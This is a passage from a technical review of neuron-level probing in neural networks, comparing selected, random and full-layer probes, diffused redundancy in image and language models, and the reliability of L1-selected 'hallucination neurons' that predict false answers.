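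The remaining test is to examine the false alarms. A neuron for women should respond to other women, while a neuron in superposition should respond to unrelated things. Deciding what counts as related requires judgement. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the athlete neurons' activations for each word in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to anything about a particular sport. The apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. A probe that reads one layer at a time also cannot detect a feature spread over several layers.

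### When a high score misleads

The labels in a dataset may not match the features that a model has learned. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with high recall but low precision for passive verbs. It activated on all passive verbs, but also on adjacent prepositions and some other past participles. Another neuron had high precision but low recall for verbs in general. It responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. Both neurons may detect something specific that grammarians have no name for. A poor F1 score shows that a neuron doesn't match the label, but it doesn't show that the neuron is polysemantic.

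High scores can also mislead, because they depend on the negative examples. If a probe for politicians compares their names with the names of other people, the best neuron might respond to anything political. If the negative examples are random words instead, the best neuron might respond to any person's name. Either neuron would score high on its dataset even though it doesn't represent politicians.

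Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 on a dataset of title tokens and random other tokens. But in ordinary papers, less than half of its activations were on the paper's title. The rest were on section titles, which are too rare among random tokens to affect the score.

An example with made-up rates shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a neuron activates on 96% of title tokens and 0.2% of other tokens. In a test set where 26% of tokens come from titles, its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.98. In real papers, perhaps one token in 1,000 belongs to the title. In a million tokens, the neuron would then activate on 960 of the 1,000 title tokens and about 2,000 of the 999,000 others. Precision falls to 32% and F1 to 0.49, even though the neuron's activation rates are the same.

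Full probes also have this problem, but they can use other neurons to tell paper titles from section titles if their training data includes enough of both. A probe with one neuron can only move its threshold. A small set of neurons that matches a full probe on an easy dataset may therefore do worse than the full probe on a harder one.

### No full probe for comparison

The main experiments of Gurnee and colleagues do not show how much accuracy a sparse probe loses compared with a full probe, because they include no F1 scores for probes trained on every neuron in a layer. The sweep over k stops at 256 and starts from the shortlist of 1,024 neurons per layer rather than the whole layer.

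The results show how quickly F1 rises with the number of neurons, but not how far it remains below a full probe's. The missing comparison hardly matters for a feature with a nearly perfect neuron, because a full probe has almost no room to do better. The results support the claim that some features need more neurons than others, but we can't tell from them how many a given feature needs to match a full probe.

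The appendix comes closest to such a comparison. It describes two types of feature that sparse probes handled badly. For one of them, whether a word contains a particular prefix or suffix, a dense probe was fairly accurate but no small set of neurons was. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the token's initial vector already contains this information, so the MLP layers don't have to recompute it.

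The other feature was whether a statement is false. They used CounterFact, a set of factual sentences with true and false endings, and hoped to find a neuron for falsehood. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. The shortlist was also 1,024 neurons long, so if they applied the same filter here, accuracy may have stopped rising only because no neurons were left to add. They suspect that even the successful probe was detecting the model's reaction to an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

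## The case that the information is spread across many neurons

Many neurons may carry much the same information about a property. If so, a probe would need enough neurons, but it wouldn't matter which ones, and randomly chosen neurons would work as well as selected ones once k was large enough. People who hold this view agree that a small probe can match a full one, but they doubt that the ranking of neurons is the reason. The main evidence comes from a 2023 study of image classifiers and two 2026 studies of language models that give false answers.

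### Random neurons in image classifiers

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained linear probes on the last layer before the output to classify other sets of images. Each probe used either the whole layer or a random subset of its neurons. In ResNet50, where this layer has 2,048 neurons, a probe on a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full probe's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories.

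To measure this diffused redundancy (DR), one chooses a tolerance δ, such as 0.9, and finds the smallest number of neurons f for which

average accuracy of probes on f random neurons / accuracy of the full probe ≥ δ

The measure is the share of the layer's n neurons that one can then discard:

DR = 1 − f / n

If 205 of 2,048 neurons are enough, DR is 0.90. Nanda and colleagues estimated DR from five random draws of neurons at each of a few subset sizes. Different draws gave very similar accuracies, which is why they call the redundancy diffused. If a few essential neurons held the information, accuracy would have varied depending on whether a draw included them.

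With δ at 0.9, the results for five of the networks were:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR10 (10 categories) | Pets (37) | CIFAR100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

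The redundancy depends on the task. A probe on ResNet50 can do without 90% of the neurons for CIFAR10 but only 20% for Flowers, where it still needs about 1,640. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more categories need more neurons. The test also allows a generous loss of accuracy, since a smaller probe can score 81% where the full probe scores 90%. Most of the loss fell on a few categories, so a small probe can do badly on some categories even when its average accuracy is high.

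For CIFAR10, probes on all five networks needed roughly 100 to 200 random neurons, although the widest layer has more than ten times as many neurons as the narrowest. A wide layer can therefore look more redundant, judged by the share of neurons discarded, simply because it is wide. This pattern doesn't hold for Flowers, where the number needed ranged from about 190 to 1,640. A version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in this layer had hardly any redundancy, and probes needed more than 90% of the layer.

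Nanda and colleagues also compared k random neurons with the top k principal components, the directions along which the activation vectors vary most. Each component is a weighted mixture of all the neurons. The principal components did better when k was below about 20% of the layer. Above that, the random neurons did about as well, so they apparently captured most of the variation that any k numbers could. Random mixtures of all the neurons did clearly worse than random neurons, so using individual neurons still helped, even though it hardly mattered which ones the probe used.

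Text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts for searching or sorting, show a similar pattern. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders on 26 tasks. With a random half of the dimensions removed, the embeddings kept about 95% of their original performance on classification and 90% on retrieval. Removing half is a milder test than removing 90%, but the result held for all six encoders.

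### False answers to medical questions

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Vankadaru and colleagues. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on about 21,000 medical questions. One was BioMistral-7B, whose result we used earlier to illustrate a random control. As each model finished reading a question, they recorded the MLP neurons in every layer (11,008 or 14,336 per layer) and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be false. They then ranked the neurons in each model's best layer by how far their AUROC was from 0.5, and compared the top k with k random neurons from the same layer.

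The selected neurons led mainly when k was below about 50. By about 300, the random neurons had caught up. Both curves peaked somewhere between 300 and 750 neurons and then declined towards the score of the full layer:

| Model | Best selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
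| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

In all four models, probes on 500 random neurons scored higher than probes on the full layer and came within 0.007 of the best selected set. The L1 probes, which kept far more neurons, did about as well as the selected sets.

The neurons also seem to share one main signal. When Vankadaru and colleagues reduced the whole layer to a single number, the activation along its first principal component, AUROC was still between 0.76 and 0.79. For BioMistral, this number did slightly better than the full probe. If the activations of thousands of neurons rise and fall largely together, any few hundred of them will give a good estimate of that shared signal.

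It is less clear what that common signal is. The questions came from four datasets with very different rates of false answers. PMC-LLaMA gave false answers to 75% of the questions in one set of medical exams and 7% of a set of automatically generated questions about research abstracts. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the dataset, without detecting anything about the particular answer.

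The published counts imply that scoring each question by its dataset's average rate of false answers would give an AUROC of 0.758 for PMC-LLaMA, just below the best probe's 0.767, and 0.770 for Meditron, compared with the best probe's 0.796. Within single datasets, the probes for these two models often did much worse, scoring only 0.55 and 0.58 on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Much of the information that Vankadaru and colleagues found spread across these two models may therefore reflect the type of question, which would probably affect many neurons.

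The other two models give better evidence. The same rule would score 0.719 for BioMistral and 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B, well below their best probes' scores of 0.808 and 0.863. Llama's probe also reached 0.85 on MedMCQA alone. Random neurons caught up at about the same point in these models, so the type of question probably doesn't explain the whole result.

### Neurons from every layer

*NeuroActiSep* looks for neurons that predict false answers to general-knowledge questions, and it draws them from all layers rather than the best one. Its ranking is a variant of the class-mean difference. In the MLP blocks of most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which, the gate, first passes through a nonlinear function. Let δ be the neuron's activation minus the value of its gate before that function. The score is

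R = | mean δ before false answers − mean δ before true answers | × ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation. A neuron thus ranks highly if δ differs between true and false answers and the neuron has a strong effect on the stream. Subtracting the gate has no obvious justification, but it did best for two of the three models among the versions the study tried. The probes also read δ × ‖w‖ instead of the plain activation.

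The study ranked the neurons on 8,000 CounterFact prompts per model, half of which the model had completed falsely. It then trained new probes on the chosen neurons for two other datasets, TriviaQA (10,000 questions each for training and testing) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions). The study did not use either dataset to choose the neurons, so luck in the selection cannot have inflated the scores.

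On TriviaQA, a linear probe on 16 selected neurons beat a linear probe on the whole hidden state of the last layer. The best results came with 512 neurons for Mistral 7B and 256 for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, out of roughly half a million in each model. Taken alone, these results seem to support the view that a few selected neurons are enough.

The results for large sets point the other way. On CounterFact, *NeuroActiSep* compared several sets of neurons, each as large as the hidden state, which has 4,096 dimensions in Mistral and Llama and 3,584 in Qwen. The AUROC of linear probes was:

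| What the probe reads | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons from all layers | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Neurons with low scores but high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Neurons with the lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Hidden state of the last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Random neurons did slightly better than selected ones in all three models, even though the ranking used labels from the same dataset. A likely reason is that scoring neurons separately selects many redundant ones. Most of the selected neurons were in the later layers, and many of these may carry overlapping information, according to the study. Randomly chosen neurons are weaker on average but more varied.

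The same table also shows a limit to this view, because thousands of the lowest-scoring neurons were almost useless. This may be partly because the study did not standardise the inputs of its linear probes, and a penalised probe can make little use of neurons with tiny activations. But even the low-scoring neurons with high variance reached only 0.57 to 0.60. By contrast, the lowest-ranked neurons in Dalvi and colleagues' translation model still predicted parts of speech fairly well. For false answers, a random set works because it includes enough informative neurons, but it is easy to construct a large set that doesn't.

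### A toy model of the curve

A toy model, whose numbers don't come from any experiment, shows why selected and random neurons might converge. Suppose every neuron is equally informative, with an average activation that differs between positive and negative examples by s standard deviations, and the noise in any two neurons has correlation r. Since the neurons are interchangeable, the best linear probe averages them.

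Averaging k neurons leaves the difference between the two groups at s. If the noise were independent, its variance would shrink to 1/k, but the correlated part doesn't average out, and the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The separation d between the groups, in standard deviations of the average, is therefore given by

d² = k s² / (1 + (k − 1) r)

As k grows, d² rises toward a limit of s² / r. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d / √2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

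Take s = 0.3 and r = 0.05 for ordinary neurons. Selected neurons might have the same signal and the same shared noise but less noise of their own. Cutting the total variance to a quarter in this way gives them s = 0.6 and r = 0.2. The AUROC is then:

| Neurons | Ordinary neurons | Less noisy neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
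| No limit | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Ten of the less noisy neurons perform as well as 50 ordinary ones, but both kinds reach the same maximum performance because the same shared noise limits them. Similarly, Vankadaru and colleagues found that selected neurons had a clear advantage in small sets but almost none by 300 neurons.

In this model, the number of neurons a probe needs depends on r, not the layer's width. With r = 0.05, 19 neurons give half the maximum d² and 361 give 95% of it, whether the layer has 1,000 neurons or 100,000. That would explain why image classifiers of very different widths needed similar numbers of neurons for CIFAR10.

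If the information is spread across many neurons, a full probe should also lose little accuracy without its best neurons, because the others carry the same signal. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* reports that replacing the selected hidden-state dimensions with their average values left the full probe's accuracy largely intact, even though a probe on those dimensions alone did well.

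Takeshita and colleagues offer some evidence against correlation as the explanation. They trained an encoder further in a way that made its dimensions less correlated, and saved copies during training. The share of performance that the copies kept after losing half their dimensions was not strongly related to the correlation between dimensions. This is a weak test because the average correlation stayed close to 0.09, and with hundreds of dimensions the toy curve is nearly flat anyway.

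Their explanation is that many dimensions slightly harm performance, so removing dimensions at random removes both helpful and harmful ones. In one encoder, E5-large, removing any one of 430 of its 1,024 dimensions improved the average classification score. But no single removal changed the score by as much as 0.001, so some of these effects could be chance.

### How a subset can beat the full probe

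The toy curve rises and then levels off, but Vankadaru and colleagues' curves fell after their peak. The toy model cannot produce a fall because its probe already has the ideal weights. A real probe has to estimate its weights from labelled examples, and each additional weight makes it easier to fit noise.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the cost exactly for a simple case. They fit a least-squares regression without any penalty on p independent features, using n examples. As long as p is at most n − 2, the expected squared error on new data is

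(signal in the features left out + noise) × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

Adding features can reduce the first factor but always increases the second. With 100 examples, the second factor is 1.11 for 10 features and 11 for 90. The error becomes infinite when the number of features is close to the number of examples, and falls again when there are many more features than examples. This is the double descent in the paper's title. If the neurons are redundant, the first few hundred capture nearly all the signal, so the first factor soon stops falling while the second keeps growing.

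The full probes in the medical study had enough weights to make the second factor large. Vankadaru and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so each probe trained on about 16,800 examples. BioMistral and Llama 3.1 8B have 14,336 neurons per layer, which gives factors of 6.8 and 6.5. The other two models have 11,008, which gives about 3. With 500 neurons, the factor is only 1.03. The gap between the 500 random neurons and the full layer is also larger for the first pair of models (0.038 and 0.044) than for the second (0.007 and 0.024). The formula is only a rough guide here because the probes were penalised logistic regressions on correlated neurons, but the match suggests that the full probes had too many weights for the data.

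A stronger penalty would probably have helped them. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied regression with an L2 penalty on independent inputs of equal variance. They proved that if one chooses the best penalty for each size, a model that uses more random directions of the input never has a higher expected error. In a related setting, where the model reads every input, the best penalty is

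λ = d σ² / ‖β‖²

where d is the number of inputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and ‖β‖² is the total strength of the signal. For the same signal and noise, 14,336 inputs need a penalty about 29 times as strong as 500 do. A researcher who uses one penalty for every k could easily choose a value that suits 500 neurons and is far too weak for the full layer.

The theorem doesn't cover real activations, which are neither independent nor equal in variance. It also covers only random subsets. A well-chosen subset could beat even an ideally penalised full probe, because choosing it adds information about which weights should be zero. Still, when a full probe does clearly worse than random neurons from its own layer, poor tuning is the first thing to suspect. Vankadaru and colleagues standardised their inputs, which rules out a problem of scale, but they do not report the penalty's strength or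 any attempt to tune it. Their full-layer scores are therefore a doubtful estimate of how much information the whole layer contains.

The linear probes in *NeuroActiSep* have similar weaknesses. The study used the same penalty setting throughout and left the inputs unscaled. For Mistral, the probe on the last layer's hidden state had 4,096 weights to fit, with about 9,600 labelled training examples from TriviaQA but only about 630 in each fold from TruthfulQA. This probe also uses different inputs from the probe on MLP neurons, so the study does not compare a subset with the whole.

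Nonlinear probes show how much the linear ones missed. The study also trained small neural networks with three hidden layers on the same inputs, this time after scaling them. The AUROC on TriviaQA, with as many selected neurons as the hidden state has dimensions, was:

| Probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, hidden state | 0.762 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| Linear, selected neurons | 0.802 | 0.742 | 0.768 |
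| Nonlinear, hidden state | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.820 |
| Nonlinear, selected neurons | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.830 |

The nonlinear probe on the hidden state beats the linear probe on selected neurons in all three models, and also on TruthfulQA. So the hidden state held plenty of information that its linear probe had failed to use. Some of the improvement may come from scaling and some from the more flexible probe, and the study doesn't separate the two. Either way, the linear probe on the last layer was a weak baseline for the 16 neurons. When both use nonlinear probes, the selected neurons and the hidden state perform similarly, though the hidden state does better for Qwen.

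These problems undermine the claim that a few hundred neurons are better than a whole layer. They matter much less for the claim that random neurons catch up with selected ones, because those two probes have the same number of weights and the same amount of data.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* supports the second claim with more carefully tuned probes. It standardised the hidden-state dimensions and chose the L2 penalty on separate data for probes on its selected neurons. The advantage of selecting neurons still shrank as the sets grew to 0.5% of the neurons, or about 650 for Llama 3.1 8B.

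### Where selection still helps

People who favour selection can reply that 300 neurons are too many to count as a few or to study one at a time, and that selection works best on small sets. The grammaticality study also found that selection works best on small sets, but its random neurons came from all layers, while many of its selected neurons were in the last layer. Part of the selected neurons' lead may therefore have come from choosing a good layer.

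*NeuroActiSep* removes this doubt by using layer-matched random sets of 4 to 256 neurons. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model at every size, and their lead was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it in sets of up to 64 neurons for Mistral and, by a small margin, up to 128 for Llama. For Qwen, they didn't beat it at any size. The advantage of a ranking can therefore disappear on a new dataset, even with only four neurons.

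Image classifiers show the same advantage when the probe uses few neurons. Nanda and colleagues tested a ResNet50 trained to classify images well from only the first 8, 16, 32 and so on of its 2,048 neurons. With very few neurons, probes on these first neurons beat probes on random neurons from other versions of ResNet50, but the random neurons soon caught up as the probes used more.

The toy model assumes that every neuron carries some of the signal. This is plausible for a broad property, such as whether a model is about to answer falsely, but less plausible for a narrow one, such as the phrase "social security", for which Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in a layer of 8,192. A random draw of 300 neurons would include all three about once in 20,000 tries and miss all three about 89% of the time. Unless many other neurons also respond to the phrase, a random set would do badly.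 None of the studies here tested random sets of several hundred neurons on such a narrow feature.

Someone using a few hundred neurons to probe for a broad property may not need to rank the neurons first. Even if a probe on 300 selected neurons matches a full probe, that doesn't show that the property is localised in those 300, because 300 others might have done the same.

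## Are the selected neurons the only ones that would do?

Once a set of neurons has a name, such as "skill neurons", it is easy to forget that other neurons might do just as well. The search for hallucination neurons is a good test case. These are MLP neurons whose activity predicts that a language model is making something up. One study selected them in six models, and later studies checked how much the choice depended on the data.

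### Nine neurons out of 458,752

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, selected the neurons as follows:

1. Ask a model TriviaQA questions ten times each. Keep 1,000 that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers falsely, without refusing.
2. Have another language model, GPT-4o, mark the words of each response that give the answer.
3. Measure every neuron's contribution at the answer words and at the other words, and average each over the response.
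4. Train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to pick out the answer words of false responses from everything else.
5. Keep the neurons with positive weights.

The contribution of neuron j at token t, a measure called CETT, is

CETTⱼ,ₜ = ‖hⱼ,ₜ‖ / ‖hₜ‖

Here hₜ is the vector that the MLP block adds to the residual stream, hⱼ,ₜ is neuron j's part of that vector, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If a neuron's part has length 1 and the whole output has length 50, the neuron's CETT is 0.02. The measure ignores sign, so a strongly negative activation counts as much as a strongly positive one.

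For the test, Gao and colleagues took one new response per question, with equal numbers of true and false ones, so guessing would score 50%. They compared the selected neurons with a probe on the same number of random neurons. Each cell gives the accuracy of the selected neurons, then that of the random ones, in percent:

| Model | Neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (web questions) | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented entities |
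|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 161 | 78.4, 61.7 | 71.5, 56.1 | 75.5, 59.4 | 91.1, 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 13 | 81.0, 61.1 | 71.3, 56.8 | 69.5, 52.8 | 86.6, 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 76.9, 62.0 | 70.7, 59.7 | 71.0, 56.0 | 71.9, 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 240 | 83.6, 65.2 | 68.6, 58.5 | 72.0, 61.8 | 95.9, 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 70.1, 56.1 | 63.3, 53.0 | 66.0, 52.9 | 43.1, 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 82.7, 68.4 | 67.2, 58.9 | 74.3, 66.9 | 96.7, 69.6 |

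The neuron counts are approximate because Gao and colleagues give only the share of all MLP neurons, from 0.01 to 0.35 per thousand, which must be multiplied by the model's total. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 40 layers of 32,768 neurons for an earlier release of Mistral Small, or 1.31 million in all, so 0.01 per thousand is about 13 neurons. Because the share is rounded, the true number could be from 7 to 19.

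The selection clearly finds something real. The selected neurons score higher in 23 of the 24 comparisons, mostly by more than ten points. They also do well on kinds of question that were not used to select them. The probes worked, without retraining, on the base versions of the models, before they were trained to follow instructions.

The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The selected neurons scored 43.1%, worse than the random ones and worse than guessing. If this test set is also balanced, a score below 50% means that the probe flagged good responses more often than false ones, which a badly placed cut-off can't explain by itself. A good response to such a question is presumably a refusal, which is rather different from a correct trivia answer, and these nine neurons apparently didn't generalize to that case.

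On TriviaQA, about 23 random neurons out of the 2.3 million in Llama 3.3 70B gave more than half of the improvement over guessing that the selected neurons gave. A probe on the random neurons was right 68.4% of the time, which is 18.4 points above guessing, compared with 32.7 points above for the selected neurons. This fits the finding that a few hundred random neurons can catch up with selected ones.

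The study does not report the accuracy of a full probe, so it shows that the selected neurons are better than random ones but not how much accuracy is lost by using so few. It also does not describe drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones, so part of the selected neurons' advantage may come from choosing good layers.

### How much the number depends on the method

The method was bound to select a small share of neurons, so "less than 0.1% of neurons" is not in itself a discovery about the model. Zou and Hastie (2005) point out in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that when there are more variables than examples, a regression with an L1 penalty keeps no more variables than there are examples. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty has the same limit. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) give an example in *Regularization Paths for Generalized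 Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* with 3,571 genes measured in 72 samples, where the L1 penalty keeps at most 72 genes.

In the hallucination study, each of the 2,000 responses gave two training examples, one for the answer words and one for the rest. A probe could therefore keep at most 4,000 neurons, which is 0.9% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17% of those in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes kept far fewer because the penalty was strong.

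Gao and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest sum of two scores: the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Suppressing many neurons tends to damage the model, so the second score favours small sets. This is sensible if one wants to edit the model later, but it means that the count of nine neurons in Llama 3.1 8B is not an estimate of how many neurons carry the signal. In the same model, an L1 probe that Vankadaru and colleagues used to predict false medical answers kept 3,046 neurons from a single layer.

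### Why an L1 penalty picks one neuron from a group

The L1 penalty also affects which neurons are in the set. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. In the training data, neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.50 with the label and neuron 2 has one of 0.49. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can standardise everything and use least squares instead of logistic regression. The L1 probe minimises

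½ × mean squared error + 0.1 × (|w₁| + |w₂|)

With neuron 1 alone, the best weight is 0.50 − 0.1 = 0.40. The prediction then already includes most of what neuron 2 could contribute. Raising neuron 2's weight from zero would reduce the error term at a rate of 0.49 − 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.098 but increase the penalty at a rate of 0.1, so neuron 2 gets a weight of exactly zero.

Now suppose that a second sample of data gives the opposite correlations, 0.49 for neuron 1 and 0.50 for neuron 2. With a few hundred examples, a difference this small can easily arise by chance. The table compares the L1 probe with an L2 probe whose penalty is 0.25 × (w₁² + w₂²):

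| Probe and sample | Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, first sample | 0.40 | 0 |
| L1, second sample | 0 | 0.40 |
| L2, first sample | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| L2, second sample | 0.19 | 0.21 |

All four probes put a total weight of about 0.40 on nearly the same signal, so their predictions hardly differ. But someone who looked only at the L1 weights would pick neuron 1 as the important one in the first sample and neuron 2 in the second.

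Zou and Hastie describe this as a general weakness of the L1 penalty. It tends to keep one variable from a highly correlated group, and which one it keeps is arbitrary. They prove that when the variables are exact copies, the penalty does not determine the choice at all.

The selection is less arbitrary when the neurons are less correlated with each other. If the correlation between the two neurons in the example were 0.7, the L1 probe would leave out neuron 2 only if its correlation with the label were below about 0.38. At 0.49, neuron 2 would stay in because it would add enough information that neuron 1 lacks.

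### A retest on two models

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, to test whether this happens in practice. An L1 probe trained on TriviaQA selected nine of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 MLP neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.811.

Since Gao and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 4B, we can compare the two studies directly. Both trained on TriviaQA and then tested the probe on other questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over true and false answers:

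| Test questions | Original study, about 35 neurons | Retest, 9 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| BioASQ | 71.0 | 78.1 |
| NQ-Open | 70.7 | 65.3 |

The average is 72.9% for the original and 71.5% for the retest, which used about a quarter as many neurons, so the result holds up well. The retest's claim to have exceeded the original on TriviaQA and BioASQ rests on comparing AUROC minus 0.5 with the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons, which are different measures.

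The retest judged responses by matching text and counted refusals as wrong, whereas the original left refusals out of its false examples. Some of the retest's "hallucinations" may therefore be refusals, and part of a probe's score could come from detecting refusals.

Having confirmed that a few neurons predict false answers, the retest asked whether they were the only ones that could. It trained separate probes on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open and ran three checks on the neurons each one kept:

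- **Correlation:** does the neuron have a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with any neuron outside the set?
- **Resampling:** if one draws the training examples again with replacement and repeats the selection, how similar are the sets?
- **Ranking:** how many of the neurons are also among the top neurons of an L2 probe?

For TriviaQA, the checks used a second run, which kept ten neurons instead of nine:

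| Training questions | Neurons kept | With a correlated partner | Overlap between resamples | Also at the top of the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 22 neurons had a correlated partner. The retest concludes that the L1 penalty was mostly picking representatives from groups of similar neurons. That is probably right, but this count alone is weak evidence for it. A correlation of 0.7 is not enough to make two neurons interchangeable, as the example above shows, though some correlations were as high as 0.973. The retest also doesn't report how many randomly chosen neurons have such a partner, and with almost 350,000 candidates, perhaps most do.

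The resampling check is more direct. It measures overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share six neurons have an overlap of 6/14 = 0.43, and two that share seven have 7/13 = 0.54. So the TriviaQA selections shared between six and seven of their ten neurons, and the rest changed with the sample.

The selection is far from arbitrary, since two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. But a third of the selected neurons change with the sample, so the method doesn't identify a unique set of hallucination neurons. In the retest, any score below 0.7 counts as a warning, though this threshold is a rule of thumb.

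These figures are also rough because the retest drew only five resamples per dataset, giving ten pairs of sets that are not independent of each other. For NQ-Open, with only four neurons per set, two sets have an overlap of 0.60 if they share three neurons but 0.33 if they share two. In a larger experiment, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated their own L1 selection with five random seeds in each of 60 settings and found an average overlap of 0.467, with a range from 0.351 to 0.640. They took this as a sign that the neurons reflect a genuine signal, although nearly the same overlap in the retest was interpreted as a warning.

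I think comparing the L1 and L2 rankings is the least informative of the three checks, although its result looks the most dramatic, with only three of 22 neurons in common. An L2 probe divides the weight among similar neurons, so even the best neuron can rank low if it has many near copies. I would therefore expect the rankings to disagree if the neurons come in groups, and their disagreement doesn't show that the L1 choices are poor.

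The retest trained this L2 probe on all the neurons, which makes it a full probe. It reports how much the rankings overlap but not the probe's score, so it is still unclear how much accuracy is lost by using only nine neurons.

### Different neurons, similar scores

The best evidence that other neurons would do comes from the retest's comparison across datasets. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The probe trained on NQ-Open still reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ without using any of the neurons that the BioASQ probe had selected. BioASQ's own probe reached 0.969, so the sets are not equally good, but much of the signal was evidently available in other neurons.

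In a second case, with larger sets, Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons of one layer by activation and again by CETT. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two lists of 500 neurons had only about 70 in common, compared with 17 expected by chance. The best probes on the two measures scored 0.863 and 0.860. Reading the activations at a different token also changed the top neurons almost completely.

The overlaps in the retest imply that no neuron was in all three selections. This finding is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the NQ-Open probe, which kept only four neurons and had an AUROC of just 0.628. A better probe might have kept more neurons, including some shared with the other selections.

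Some neurons seem to recur. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected on both TriviaQA and BioASQ for Gemma, and on BioASQ for MedGemma. According to the retest, it is worth studying further but may only represent a group of similar neurons.

Someone who just wants a detector that takes little compute can use whichever neurons the probe returns. But the nine neurons are a sample from a larger group, so someone who studies them one by one to learn where in the model hallucination happens could get a misleading picture of the whole. A simple further test would be to delete the selected neurons from the data, retrain the L1 probe on the rest and measure how far its accuracy falls. A very small drop would show that other neurons can do the job almost as well.

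### Law, morals and computer code

Gao and colleagues tested their neurons on new questions, but these were all short factual ones. Vaddi and Vaddi asked whether hallucination neurons carry over to other subjects. They took five models with three to eight billion parameters and 1,000 examples from each of six domains, trained an L1 probe on each domain, and tested it on all six. Their measure of contribution was a neuron's activation times the length of its output vector, without dividing by the size of the block's output. The AUROC, averaged over the models, was:

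| Trained on | Form of the answer | Same domain | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Free text | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | One of five options | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Financial sentiment | One of three labels | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | One of four options | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Moral judgement | One of two labels | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Flaws in computer code | One of two labels | 0.585 | 0.507 |

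The probes averaged 0.783 in their own domain and 0.563 in the others, which is not much better than guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge have different hallucination neurons, and that a detector must be retrained for each.

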